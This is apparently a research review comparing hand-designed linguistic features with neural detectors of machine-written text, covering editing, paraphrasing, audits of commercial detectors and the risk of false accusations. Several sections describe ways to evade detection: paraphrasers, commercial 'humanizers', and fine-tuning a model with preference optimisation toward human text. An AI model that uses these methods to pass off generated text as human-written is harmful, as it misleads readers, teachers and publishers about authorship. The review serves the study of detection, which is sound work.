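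Generated text had higher entropy than human text by about one standard deviation, and higher lexical diversity by about two. Using all 14 features, the detector was right 91.7% of the time. Length explains little of this, since accuracy was still 91.0% without the word and sentence counts. But the result depends heavily on the model:

| Model that generated the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 99.1% |
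| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | 98% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.6% |

These conditions favour the detectors, because each was trained on text from the model it had to recognise. The detectors for the last three models still got about one text in five wrong. Two of those models are the only commercial ones in the study.

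Shan and colleagues describe high entropy and high lexical diversity as consistent signs of generated text, which fits the older open models. For GPT-OSS 120B, however, scrambling the lexical diversity values did not affect accuracy, and for the two commercial models entropy was not among the five most useful features. GPT-5.4-mini's text differed from human text mainly in its readability and its shares of consonants and vowels, which are hard to explain as signs of machine authorship.

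Shan and colleagues found that editing had a different effect from generation. Lexical diversity and entropy are both higher in generated text, whereas editing raised lexical diversity slightly (Cohen's *d* = 0.24) and lowered entropy slightly (*d* = −0.28). Here *d* is the average change in a feature divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

Part of this difference is probably about length. Shortening a text raises its lexical diversity, and it also lowers entropy by leaving room for fewer different words. The editors usually shortened the texts. The changes for five of the eight types of edit, again in Cohen's *d*, fit this explanation fairly well:

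| Type of edit | Number of words | Lexical diversity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding detail | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.47 |
| Grammar | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| Tone and style | −0.27 | +0.49 | +0.12 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.42 | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| Concision | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.61 |

When GPT-OSS 120B edited text, it kept the word count almost constant and raised entropy (*d* = 0.44), as generation does. A comparison at equal length might therefore show that editing moves text part of the way towards generated text.

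Another of the study's conclusions is unreliable because the figures behind it contradict each other. Shan and colleagues call lexical density the strongest sign of editing, with a *d* of −3.10, which would mean that editors sharply reduce the share of content words. But their breakdown by type of edit shows lexical density unchanged for grammar fixes and higher for the other seven types. An overall average can't be strongly negative if none of its parts are, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

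The classification results don't depend on that number. AUROC was 0.98 for edited against generated text and 0.80 for edited against human text. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector flagged only 17.5% of the edited ones, and at 5% it flagged 33.8%. These figures come from edited versions of just 20 human texts, and the training data included other edited versions of the same 20. The detector's ability to tell edited from generated text seems to hold more widely, since it correctly chose "edited" over "generated" about 93% of the time on edited versions of the other 980 texts.

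A detector trained only on human and generated text has to label edited text as one or the other. Shan and colleagues' detector of this kind labelled about 28% of the edited texts as machine-written. The share was 8.5% when the language model had changed at most 20% of the words, and 32% when it had changed between 60% and 80%.

The 14 features miss some traces of editing. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in the edited texts as in the human texts, and "consequently" appeared 21 times as often. EditLens, a neural detector that processes the words themselves, was much better at separating edited from human text.

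Models can also rework human writing by translating it, and the result seems quite hard to detect. Kirichenko cites CoAT, a Russian collection of 246,000 texts, on which detectors recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine translations with only 62%.

### When a model rewrites machine text

Research on disguised text began with likelihood-based detectors. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) used DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter network built to paraphrase whole passages. In its best-known result, cited in *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026), paraphrasing cut the share of machine texts that DetectGPT caught at a 1% false positive rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. In 2024 the RAID benchmark tested detectors on six million texts from 11 models. According to Kirichenko's summary, detection collapsed when texts were edited to evade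 it or when models sampled their words differently.

How much paraphrasing weakens detection depends on the paraphraser as well as the detector. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) used a weaker, T5-based paraphraser, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell by only 1.5 to 2.7 points out of 100. A strong paraphraser can even make detection easier. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) found that paraphrasing Reddit comments with DIPPER raised Binoculars' AUROC from 79 to 83, while paraphrasing them with GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 68.

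Linguistic features have been tested less often. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) ran 201 machine-generated texts through GPTinf, a commercial tool whose makers promise it will evade every detector. One of their detectors used five features: word length, lexical diversity, punctuation, variation in sentence length, and the share of very common words.

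| Detector | F1, original texts | F1, paraphrased texts |
|---|---|---|
| Five linguistic features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |

By Shportko and Verbitsky's own figures, the linguistic features lost the least of the three, although they call RoBERTa the most resilient. But the features started from a low score, so their small loss is weak evidence of resilience. The paraphrased texts made up half of a balanced test set, on which a program that labelled everything "machine" would score an F1 of 0.667 for the machine class. If the reported F1 is also for the machine class, the features' score of 0.668 is no evidence that they still work. The scores on original texts also come from a much larger test set, so the change of test set may account for part of each loss.

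Madler tested features of document structure, such as whether a post announces its thesis before the first section and whether it restates the thesis at the end. The data were 2,250 company blog posts written before ChatGPT, plus versions of each written by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another language model read every post and answered a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about it. A classifier then used either the answers to 176 questions about structure or the answers to 27 about style.

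Each of the five models then reworded its own posts in the test set. Each model was told to remove seven kinds of phrasing that professional editors associate with machine text, and to keep every claim, fact and link.

| Features | Macro-F1, original posts | Macro-F1, reworded posts |
|---|---|---|
| 176 structural | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| 27 stylistic | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| All 203 | 98.0 | 97.3 |

The structural classifier misclassified 18 of 1,450 reworded posts as human-written, compared with nine before the rewording. It also labelled about 7% of the human posts as machine-written, which is a larger problem for anyone using it.

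Madler describes the rewording as substantial because, on average, 73% of each post's 13-word sequences no longer appeared word for word. This measure makes a light edit look heavy, since changing one word breaks every sequence that contains it. Replacing every thirteenth word would leave no 13-word sequence intact. Claude kept 53.5% of the original sequences and DeepSeek 48.9%, while Gemini kept only 0.3%. The structural classifier scored 95.9 on the posts that Gemini reworded and 95.3 on Claude's, so more thorough rewording didn't make detection harder.

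The more important limitation is that the instructions preserved much of what the classifier measures. A model that has to keep every claim will tend to leave the argument in the same order, so the structural features should survive. The stylistic features also lost only a point, which suggests that the test was mild for them too. Madler, who sells a product for getting web pages into AI search results, did not test any tools designed to evade detectors. The study's word-level classifiers scored 99 to 100 on the original posts, but it gives no score for them on the reworded ones, so it doesn't show that structure survives rewording better than word choice does.

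A similar doubt applies to *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling* (Tasnim and Khondoker, 2026). The detector combines style measurements with a neural network's representation of the meaning. Its accuracy was 80.98%, and its F1 fell by 2.52% after paraphrasing. Tasnim and Khondoker don't say in the abstract what did the paraphrasing or how much of the text it changed. The most informative feature was the number of words. Most paraphrasers leave a text at about the same length, so a detector that depends on length can still work after paraphrasing, even if it detects nothing about the style.

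Most of these tests altered only the machine texts, but people also put their own writing through paraphrasers. Shill and Nandi paraphrased 100 human and 100 machine documents, five times each. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for separating human from machine texts fell from 0.95 on the originals to 0.81 on the paraphrases. They conclude that a paraphrase reflects the paraphraser more than the original author. If this also holds for linguistic features, a person who runs their own essay through a paraphraser gives it some of the tool's style.

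### When a person edits machine text

In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) had experts improve the output of ten models on tasks ranging from summaries to creative writing. Detectors tended to miss the texts that the experts had edited, but rarely classified versions edited by language models as human-written.

Ordinary people seem to change less when they edit a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts in which a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves.

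Baumler and colleagues compared the texts with a neural network trained to recognise authors, and expressed the differences in standard deviations:

- Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, by 0.55.
- The edited texts were still much closer to machine text than to the same person's unassisted writing, by 1.43.
- Different people's edited texts resembled each other more than their unassisted texts did, by 1.42.

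The participants rated their edited drafts as no less representative of their own style than the texts they had written alone. They had no reason to hide anything, so they could stop as soon as a draft felt right. Beemo's experts, by contrast, had to make the text good.

Neither study reports how particular features, such as commas or parts of speech, changed. The network's result suggests that many of them would survive this sort of editing, but someone would have to count them to be sure.

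### When someone hides the origin

Companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors will label it human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared texts before and after rewriting by one such program, Undetectable AI. The program mainly changed the kinds of vocabulary that two commercial detectors already associated with machine writing, and left other properties, such as the share of numbers, unchanged. This is roughly what one would expect from a product developed against existing detectors, so a detector that uses different features might still work.

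These tools can also change or remove facts in the text. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted passages survived the rewriting. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that had any. Many of the altered "quotations" were only sample phrases in quotation marks, but ten of the 11 tools still altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents. A reader can check for errors such as a wrong date, though they don't prove that a machine wrote the text.

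Another approach is to change the model itself. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, did this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, to find out how much detectors rely on style. They had each model write news articles and research abstracts from the titles of real ones, then paired each generated text with the human text of the same title. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the human version more probable relative to the model's. About 6,000 to 7,000 pairs were enough for this training.

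They chose the pairs in two ways. One was random. The other looked up the ten features that best separated human from machine text and picked the pairs that differed most on them. The table gives the macro-F1 of a support vector machine that used linguistic features and had trained on each model's original output:

| Model and kind of text | Original model | After random pairs | After feature-guided pairs |
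|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, news | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Llama, abstracts | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemma, abstracts | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The attack worked well on news but poorly on abstracts. It also worked against neural detectors. The score of a RoBERTa network trained on the same data fell from 1.00 to 0.52 on Llama's news articles.

Pedrotti and colleagues present the method as a way to bring a model's style closer to human style, but their measurements only partly support this. After training on random pairs, Llama's news articles had moved further from the human ones on 13 of 18 features, including word length and the shares of nouns and punctuation. The share of proper nouns moved closer. The overall separation between human and machine texts, measured on a scale where 1 is complete separation, stayed at 0.76 after this training and fell only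 to 0.71 with the feature-guided pairs.

So the detector seems to have failed mainly because Llama's style had changed, and much less because it had become more like human writing. If so, retraining the detector on the new output should help it recover, as it did when Fröhling and Zubiaga retrained theirs on GPT-2's restricted output. But retraining requires samples from the altered model, and someone who altered a model privately has no reason to supply them.

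When people were asked to pick the machine-written text from a pair, most were right between 40% and 60% of the time, both before and after training, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Disguised text may keep some of its original style even when simple features fail to detect it. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that a detector using learned representations of style still identified most disguised text. It missed text rewritten to imitate a particular person until they pooled several documents.

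### The cost of publishing the features

If people can understand how a detector works, they can also edit text to evade it. KatFishNet is already an example. skills.sh's *humanizer*, a public Korean writing tool, cites the KatFishNet paper's AUROC figures for commas, parts of speech and spacing, and lists heavy comma use and rigidly consistent spacing among the patterns to rewrite. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes a similar case in English, a Claude Code plugin that uses a list written by Wikipedia volunteers to help people recognise machine text as a guide to what the model should avoid.

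The closest thing to a test of the Korean tool is Park and colleagues' revision experiment. They gave Solar similar advice, which weakened the comma detector only modestly on essays. A model that followed the advice more closely would probably weaken it more.

Words known as signs of model-written text can become less common in published papers within a few years. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several other words became much rarer in research abstracts soon after people identified them as ChatGPT favourites in early 2024. "Significant", a less conspicuous favourite, kept becoming more common. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that papers written with a model's help used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in early 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, while the share of papers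 written with such help rose past half.

A sign of model-written text can weaken after it is publicized without disappearing. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million articles, found that marker words peaked in June 2025 and had fallen 12% by December. They were still nearly twice as common as the pre-ChatGPT trend would predict.

It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to publicity. Authors may be deleting the words they have read about, but companies also change their models, as they did with em dashes. The engineering study can't separate these causes. The timing of the fall in "delve" suggests that publicity played some part, either through authors or through developers who read the same articles.

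Keeping a detector's features secret would protect it from people who edit text by hand from a list of those features, but would do little against someone who can train a model. In three of the four comparisons by Pedrotti and colleagues, training a model on random pairs of human and machine text hurt the feature-based detector more than training it on pairs chosen using knowledge of the detector's most important features. Secrecy would also prevent outside checks such as Kim and Lee's, which showed how much KatFishNet depends on text length and comma counts.

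## How do hand-designed features compare with neural classifiers?

On ordinary machine text, a well-trained neural detector usually beats hand-designed features, and the best commercial detectors make very few mistakes. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram on 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the passages from each model.

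Hand-designed features are still useful in some ways, because they can lower the false positive rate when combined with a neural network, they take less compute to run, and a person can look up what each one means. KatFishNet's win over a neural network is the most striking result for features in Korean, but that network was poorly chosen.

### What a network can learn

A fine-tuned network and a feature-based detector both end with much the same step, a weighted sum w·x + b, but they obtain x differently. RoBERTa splits a text into pieces of words and represents each piece by a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates every list using the lists for the other pieces, so the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. In the smaller version of RoBERTa, x is the resulting list of 768 numbers that represents the whole text. Training adjusts the weights in all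 the layers, so it changes both the features and how much each one counts.

A comma counter treats the invented sentences "The council repaired the bridge, improving access for residents" and "We packed bread, cheese and apples" alike, because each has one comma. A neural network can learn that a comma before an *-ing* clause about some benefit is typical of chat models and that a comma in a list of food isn't, even if no one thought of the distinction.

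The same freedom lets a network learn accidental patterns in the data, as RoBERTa did with the line breaks in research abstracts. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own detector, gives another example. In its sample from one collection of scientific papers, the human text is all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, while the machine text has normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on such pairs could do very well just by recognising lower case.

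Feature-based detectors also rely on shortcuts. One of Pudasaini and colleagues' detectors relied on the number of paragraphs, which they could discover because that named feature was at the top of their list. A neural network's 768 numbers have no names, so a developer has to guess what the shortcut might be, remove it from some texts and see whether the verdicts change.

### The head-to-head results

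The table collects direct comparisons from the studies above. The Korean scores are AUROCs out of 100.

| Feature-based detector | Trained on | Tested on | Features | Network | Strength of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KatFishNet, commas | Korean essays by pupils and GPT-4o | Essays by three other models | 94.9 | 65.9 | Weak: started from English and Chinese |
| KatFishNet, commas, in Kim and Lee's rerun | The same | The same | 95.6 | 94.1 | Fair: the same network with its weights frozen |
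| KoLingProbe | Korean essays matched for length and punctuation | Clean essays of the same kind | 91.2 | 99.5 | Strong: XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task |
| DependencyAI | English texts by people and six models | The same kinds of text (seven-way accuracy) | 88.9% | 97.0% | Strong: fine-tuned RoBERTa |
| DependencyAI | The same, without WikiHow | WikiHow articles (seven-way accuracy) | 44.3% | 68.4% | Strong: fine-tuned RoBERTa |
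| Ochab and colleagues' entry | 563,571 texts from seven datasets | PAN 2025 contest (mean score) | 0.897 | 0.989 | Strong: the contest winner, with its own training data |
| Pedrotti and colleagues' support vector machine | Human news and Llama's imitations | More of the same (macro-F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | Strong: fine-tuned RoBERTa |
| The same | The same | News by Llama after training towards human writing (macro-F1) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.52 | Strong, but trained only on the original Llama |

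On undisguised text, the strong networks outperformed hand-designed features in every comparison in the table. KatFishNet's 29-point lead over a neural network shrank to 1.5 points when Kim and Lee used that network more sensibly.

Beating a neural classifier can mean little if the classifier was trained on text unlike the text being tested. The open detector in Jabarian and Imas's audit is a RoBERTa network that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output. On text from 2025 models, its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.78, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of the human passages. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report that the same kind of network, after fine-tuning on suitable data, had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on all four kinds of text in the DetectRL benchmark, where Binoculars scored between 0.77 and 0.94. A feature-based detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would easily beat the old network and lose badly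 to the fine-tuned one, but neither result would be strong evidence about the features.

There are some real exceptions. DependencyAI beat a fine-tuned XLM-R, which is a suitable rival, in Russian, English and German. El Attar and colleagues' detector also seems roughly level with Longformer, a network fine-tuned on MAGE. Its AUROC was 0.951 when both the kind of text and the model family were new, while Rivera Soto and colleagues give Longformer 0.95 for new kinds of text and 0.93 for new models. (El Attar and colleagues had added three models to the benchmark, so the comparison is only approximate.)

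Hand-designed features also lost less performance than the neural network when Pedrotti and colleagues altered Llama, and when Kim and Lee added typing errors to machine-written essays. This is some evidence that the features are more robust, but a macro-F1 of 0.69 would still be too low for most purposes.

### An audit of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas used news articles, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, all from before 2020. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to write passages of the same length on the same topics, then ran every machine passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer.

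They also proposed a "policy cap", meaning that the user first fixes the highest acceptable false positive rate and then chooses whichever detector misses the least machine text. The ranges below run from the best result to the worst across models, and also across genres for AUROC and StealthGPT:

| Detector | AUROC | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
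| Pangram | 0.998–1.000 | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984–1.000 | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0.960–1.000 | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 26–77% |
| Open RoBERTa | 0.396–0.785 | over 99% | over 99% | 15–95% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate seems to come from tied scores. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all its scores must lie close to 0 or 1. About 14 human passages apparently got the same top score as most of the machine ones. No threshold can avoid flagging those 14 and still flag anything else, so GPTZero flags nothing when the false positive rate is capped below 0.71%.

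Short passages were harder to classify. About 160 passages per model had fewer than 50 words, and OriginalityAI returned no score for some of them. On reviews and blogs of this length, Pangram missed at most 7% of machine passages and GPTZero at most 20%. Pangram's highest miss rate, 22% on Claude Opus 4's short news passages, is probably two passages out of nine, since every detector's miss rate for short news is a multiple of one ninth. Some short passages may also have been unusually easy, such as one Jabarian and Imas print in which Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to write a joke.

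The audit probably makes all the commercial detectors look slightly better than they are. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds for the caps on the same passages they used for testing. The human passages also come from public collections, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews, and companies train on public collections too, so some of the passages may have been in a detector's training data. Pangram's result at the fixed threshold of 0.5 has only the second problem.

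The audit did not include a feature-based detector, but its description of the data shows one consistent difference. The machine passages had a higher average share of distinct words than human passages of similar length in all 24 combinations of model and genre. For Amazon reviews, the human average was 0.79 and the models' averages were between 0.85 and 0.89. A vocabulary feature would therefore have been somewhat informative, but it would have been nearly useless for GPT-4.1 on novels, where the model's average was 0.519 and the human average was 0.513.

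### What the developers report

GPTZero's own paper gives a very different ranking. Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero on five kinds of text by four recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It caught between 97.4% and 99.7% of the machine texts, while Pangram caught 87.2% to 99.8% and OriginalityAI 82.6% to 99.2%. Binoculars, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, caught 42% of the machine-written essays and none of the research abstracts.

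Adam and colleagues report that GPTZero caught 93.5% of 1,000 disguised texts and Pangram caught 49.7%. In the earlier independent audit, Pangram was far better than GPTZero at detecting disguised texts. The two tests used different detector versions and different humanizers, and GPTZero may well have improved. But GPTZero's company had also fine-tuned its detector on output from a list of humanizers, and the nine in the 1,000-text test seem to come from that list, an advantage Pangram did not have.

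Pangram's developer has published its own favourable comparison. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much a language model has edited a text. They converted each human text and its edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the editing by the distance between the two lists. They then fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model to predict this distance from the edited version alone.

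In a three-way test with human, edited and generated texts, EditLens had a macro-F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.727 for GPTZero and 0.695 for Pangram's ordinary detector. The test used the same language models and kinds of text as the training data, but new editing instructions. EditLens's score fell only slightly on emails, which were absent from training (0.866), and on text from an unseen Llama model (0.850). Adam and colleagues report that GPTZero recognised 90% of 4,631 polished texts, using their own definition of polishing. Each company does best on a test it designed, so outside tests are preferable.

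### A later independent test

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors as they were in June 2026. It used 495 human passages by 99 established authors and 594 passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For half of the machine passages, the model received only a short request, such as one for a story about a lost dog. For the other half, it read five passages by one author and then imitated that author's style.

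| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Short request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Style imitation, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Style imitation of scientists, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram detected all 99 passages that GPT-5.5 wrote from short requests. When Ren and colleagues tested Pangram soon after the release of the slightly older GPT-5.4, it missed most of that model's texts, so the company has probably retrained it since. But Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists, which took only a prompt with five examples to produce.

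Pangram and GPTZero can return a verdict of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

Sixteen of OriginalityAI's 19 false positives were fiction, and it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the fiction passages. By contrast, The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and OriginalityAI reliably recognised human texts in a test by the American writers' organisation. The article also notes that recognising human texts does not prove that a detector catches machine-written ones.

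### Combining features with a network

The simplest way to combine two detectors is to average their scores. This helps if the detectors are about equally good and make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in their scores are independent, each with a variance of 1. The error in the average then has a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, half that of either detector. If the second detector is much noisier, with a variance of 9, the average has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5 and is worse than the first detector alone. Giving the good detector a weight of 0.9 and the noisy one 0.1 lowers the variance to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, slightly better than the first detector alone.

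Noise of this kind is probably why KatFishNet did worse on abstracts with the average of its three detectors than with commas alone.

*Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) combines three detectors with unequal weights. The first is a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The second, a likelihood-based detector, makes 20 slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies. The third is a random forest with five features: the share of distinct words, the variation in sentence length, the depth of grammatical nesting, the use of very common words, and predictability under a simple word-sequence model.

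Kristanto and colleagues chose the weights by trying every combination in steps of 0.05 on a separate set of texts and keeping the one with the best F1. That combination gave RoBERTa a weight of about 0.55, the likelihood score 0.30 and the features 0.15. The machine-written training texts all came from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while those in the test came from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a paraphraser.

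| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | Human scientific texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features | 78.5% | 0.850 | – |
| Likelihood | 87.1% | 0.925 | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa | 89.2% | 0.945 | 8.9% |
| Plain average of all three | 92.5% | 0.967 | – |
| Weighted average of all three | 94.2% | 0.978 | 5.8% |
| Weighted average without the features | 92.0% | 0.969 | 8.6% |

The features are the weakest of the three detectors, but removing them raises the false positive rate by about half. Suppose a human article with formulaic phrasing scores 0.7 from RoBERTa, 0.3 from the likelihood score and 0.1 from the features. With weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the total is 0.385 + 0.09 + 0.015 = 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. Without the features, the other two weights rise to about 0.65 and 0.35, the total becomes 0.56, and the detector flags the article.

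The result is plausible, but the published numbers are inconsistent. In the table of overall results, the combination caught 93.1% of the machine texts, but its accuracies on the three sources of machine text in the test were 91.6%, 90.9% and 87.3%. The overall figure should be an average of these three, so it can't be higher than all of them. Someone else therefore needs to repeat the experiment to check the gain from adding features.

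Kristanto and colleagues also tried learning the weights with a logistic regression, but this gave no consistent benefit. The regression sometimes overfitted the separate set of texts used to learn the weights, especially when those texts differed from the test texts, so a combination can also make detection worse in such cases.

Another approach is to give one network both the words and the hand-designed features. *Robust and Efficient Detection of Large Language Model-Generated Text* (Mostafa, Ismail and Aref, 2026) combines these features with a network that processes the words in order, and reports 98% accuracy on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. To know whether the features contributed to this accuracy, one would have to test the same network without them. HC3 is also a risky test because the spacing in its human answers may give them away. The human example that Adam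 and colleagues print from HC3 Plus, an extended version of the collection, has spaces before its commas and full stops. If this is common in HC3, a detector could score well by recognizing it.

Combining hand-designed features with neural classifiers is most promising for edited text. The 14 features of Shan and colleagues are better than EditLens at distinguishing edited text from generated text, but worse at distinguishing edited text from human text. Using the features and EditLens together improved performance on both tasks. By the arithmetic above, combining detectors should help most when they have different strengths.

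### Learned style as a middle course

A detector can also learn to represent style without anyone listing the features. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a style network on about a million Reddit posts by 63,184 people. The network helps to rebuild a human text from its paraphrase, while another network, with frozen weights, supplies the meaning. The style network is therefore most useful when it captures what the meaning leaves out, such as punctuation and word choice.

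To use it as a detector, one needs a few texts known to come from the suspected model. The program averages their style representations and measures how close a new text is to that average. Rivera Soto and colleagues scored it by the part of the AUROC that covers false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Detector | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
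| Learned style | 69 | 96 |
| Best earlier style network at five examples | 60 | 89 |
| Network that represents meaning | 52 | 62 |
| Binoculars (needs no examples) | 69 | 69 |

The style network's 96 is impressive because both the language models and the kinds of text were new to it. But the five examples came from the same model and the same kind of text as the passages it had to detect. A teacher who suspects a student of using a chatbot rarely knows which one, though the teacher can easily generate essays with several chatbots and compare them with the student's.

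Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a version that needs no examples when it is used. It learns from MAGE to place machine texts close together and treats anything far from them as human. It scored 78 on the same scale, against 81 for Longformer. Its ordinary AUROC was higher than Longformer's on new models (97 against 93) and lower on new kinds of text (91 against 95).

The network has not fully separated style from topic. One test compares a sentence with two others, one in the same style on a different topic and one with the same meaning in a different style. A network that represented only style would always match the sentence to the one in the same style. This network did so 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, so meaning usually outweighed style. The best network in the comparison scored 30%, and an older one scored only 5%. However, topic can't explain most of the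 detection result, because the network that represents meaning reached only 62.

### Cost and data

Price is a weak reason to choose hand-designed features unless there is a lot of text to check. At the 2025 prices in the audit, checking 10,000 news articles of about 460 words would cost $229 with Pangram, $417 with OriginalityAI and $573 with GPTZero. A school could afford that, but a website with ten million short reviews would pay Pangram about $38,000, which makes a detector that runs on ordinary processors more attractive. Such a detector also lets a school keep its students' essays on its own computers.

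The amount of training data depends more on how much a detector is meant to do than on whether it uses hand-designed features or a neural network. GPTZero's database has about 28.5 million documents. Thai and colleagues needed only 60,000 texts to train EditLens because they started from a large pretrained language model, and they estimate that the dataset cost $530 to create. Ochab and colleagues used more than half a million texts for a feature-based detector.

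### Does a list of weights explain a verdict?

The weights in a logistic regression accurately describe its calculation, but they may not be a useful explanation, because quite different weights can produce the same classification.

Suppose a detector uses commas per sentence and the share of sentences with a comma, and the two almost always rise and fall together. In one text both have a standardised value of 1.5. Here are three invented detectors:

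| Detector | Weight for commas per sentence | Weight for share of sentences with a comma | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

All three detectors would give nearly the same verdict on nearly every text. But according to detector C's weights, having commas in many sentences is a sign of human writing. A small change in the training texts could produce one of these detectors instead of another. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping only one feature from each group of similar features, or by reporting the contribution of the whole group.

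Many feature-based detectors don't have such a list. Ochab and colleagues' entry, for example, averages ten large collections of decision trees. A person can look up what any feature means but can't follow the calculation, so they need a method such as SHAP to explain the result, as they would with a neural network.

GPTZero explains its verdicts differently, by scoring each sentence on how much its presence changes the verdict. In a check on 100 documents, removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered the estimated probability of machine authorship. The scores show which sentences to examine, but not what in them affected the verdict. Adam and colleagues also concede that the method may not pick out the most important sentences.

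A hand-designed feature gives the reader more definite information than a neural classifier does, for example that the sentences are unusually even in length. The reader can check this by measuring the sentences, but can't learn from the detector whether the evenness came from a chatbot, a grammar checker or a teacher who marks down long sentences.

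## Can these features justify accusing a writer?

Linguistic features can be a reason to look more closely at a text, but they are too weak to justify an accusation on their own. Suppose a school receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by language models. If it relied on a detector that catches 56% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, it would accuse 65 writers, nine of them innocent. If it instead accused everyone whose essay contained an em dash, it might accuse about 211 writers, of whom 179 would be innocent.

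It is less clear whether these false positives mainly affect particular groups. Some early detectors flagged non-native writers of English far too often, but a large test of a detector that used linguistic features found no such bias. Detectors that treat spelling and spacing errors as signs of human writing may even be less likely to wrongly flag learners and more likely to wrongly flag careful writers.

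### How many of the accused are innocent?

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know more than the detector's false positive rate. What matters is the share of flagged writers who are innocent, which depends on how many of the essays are machine-written. The table assumes 100 machine essays and 900 human ones:

| Detector | Machine essays caught | Human essays flagged | Accused writers who are innocent |
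|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 56%, flags 1% of human texts | 56 | 9 | 14% |
| Catches 75%, flags 5% of human texts | 75 | 45 | 38% |
| Flags any em dash | 32 | 179 | 85% |

The first row uses KoLingProbe's average on generated Korean text. The 75% is invented, to reflect that a looser threshold would catch more machine text. The last row uses Czuma's 2025 rates for medical papers that declared the use of a model (32.1%) and for the rest (19.9%), treating the rest as human-written. If the school picked writers at random, 90% of them would be innocent, so the em dash rule is barely better than picking at random.

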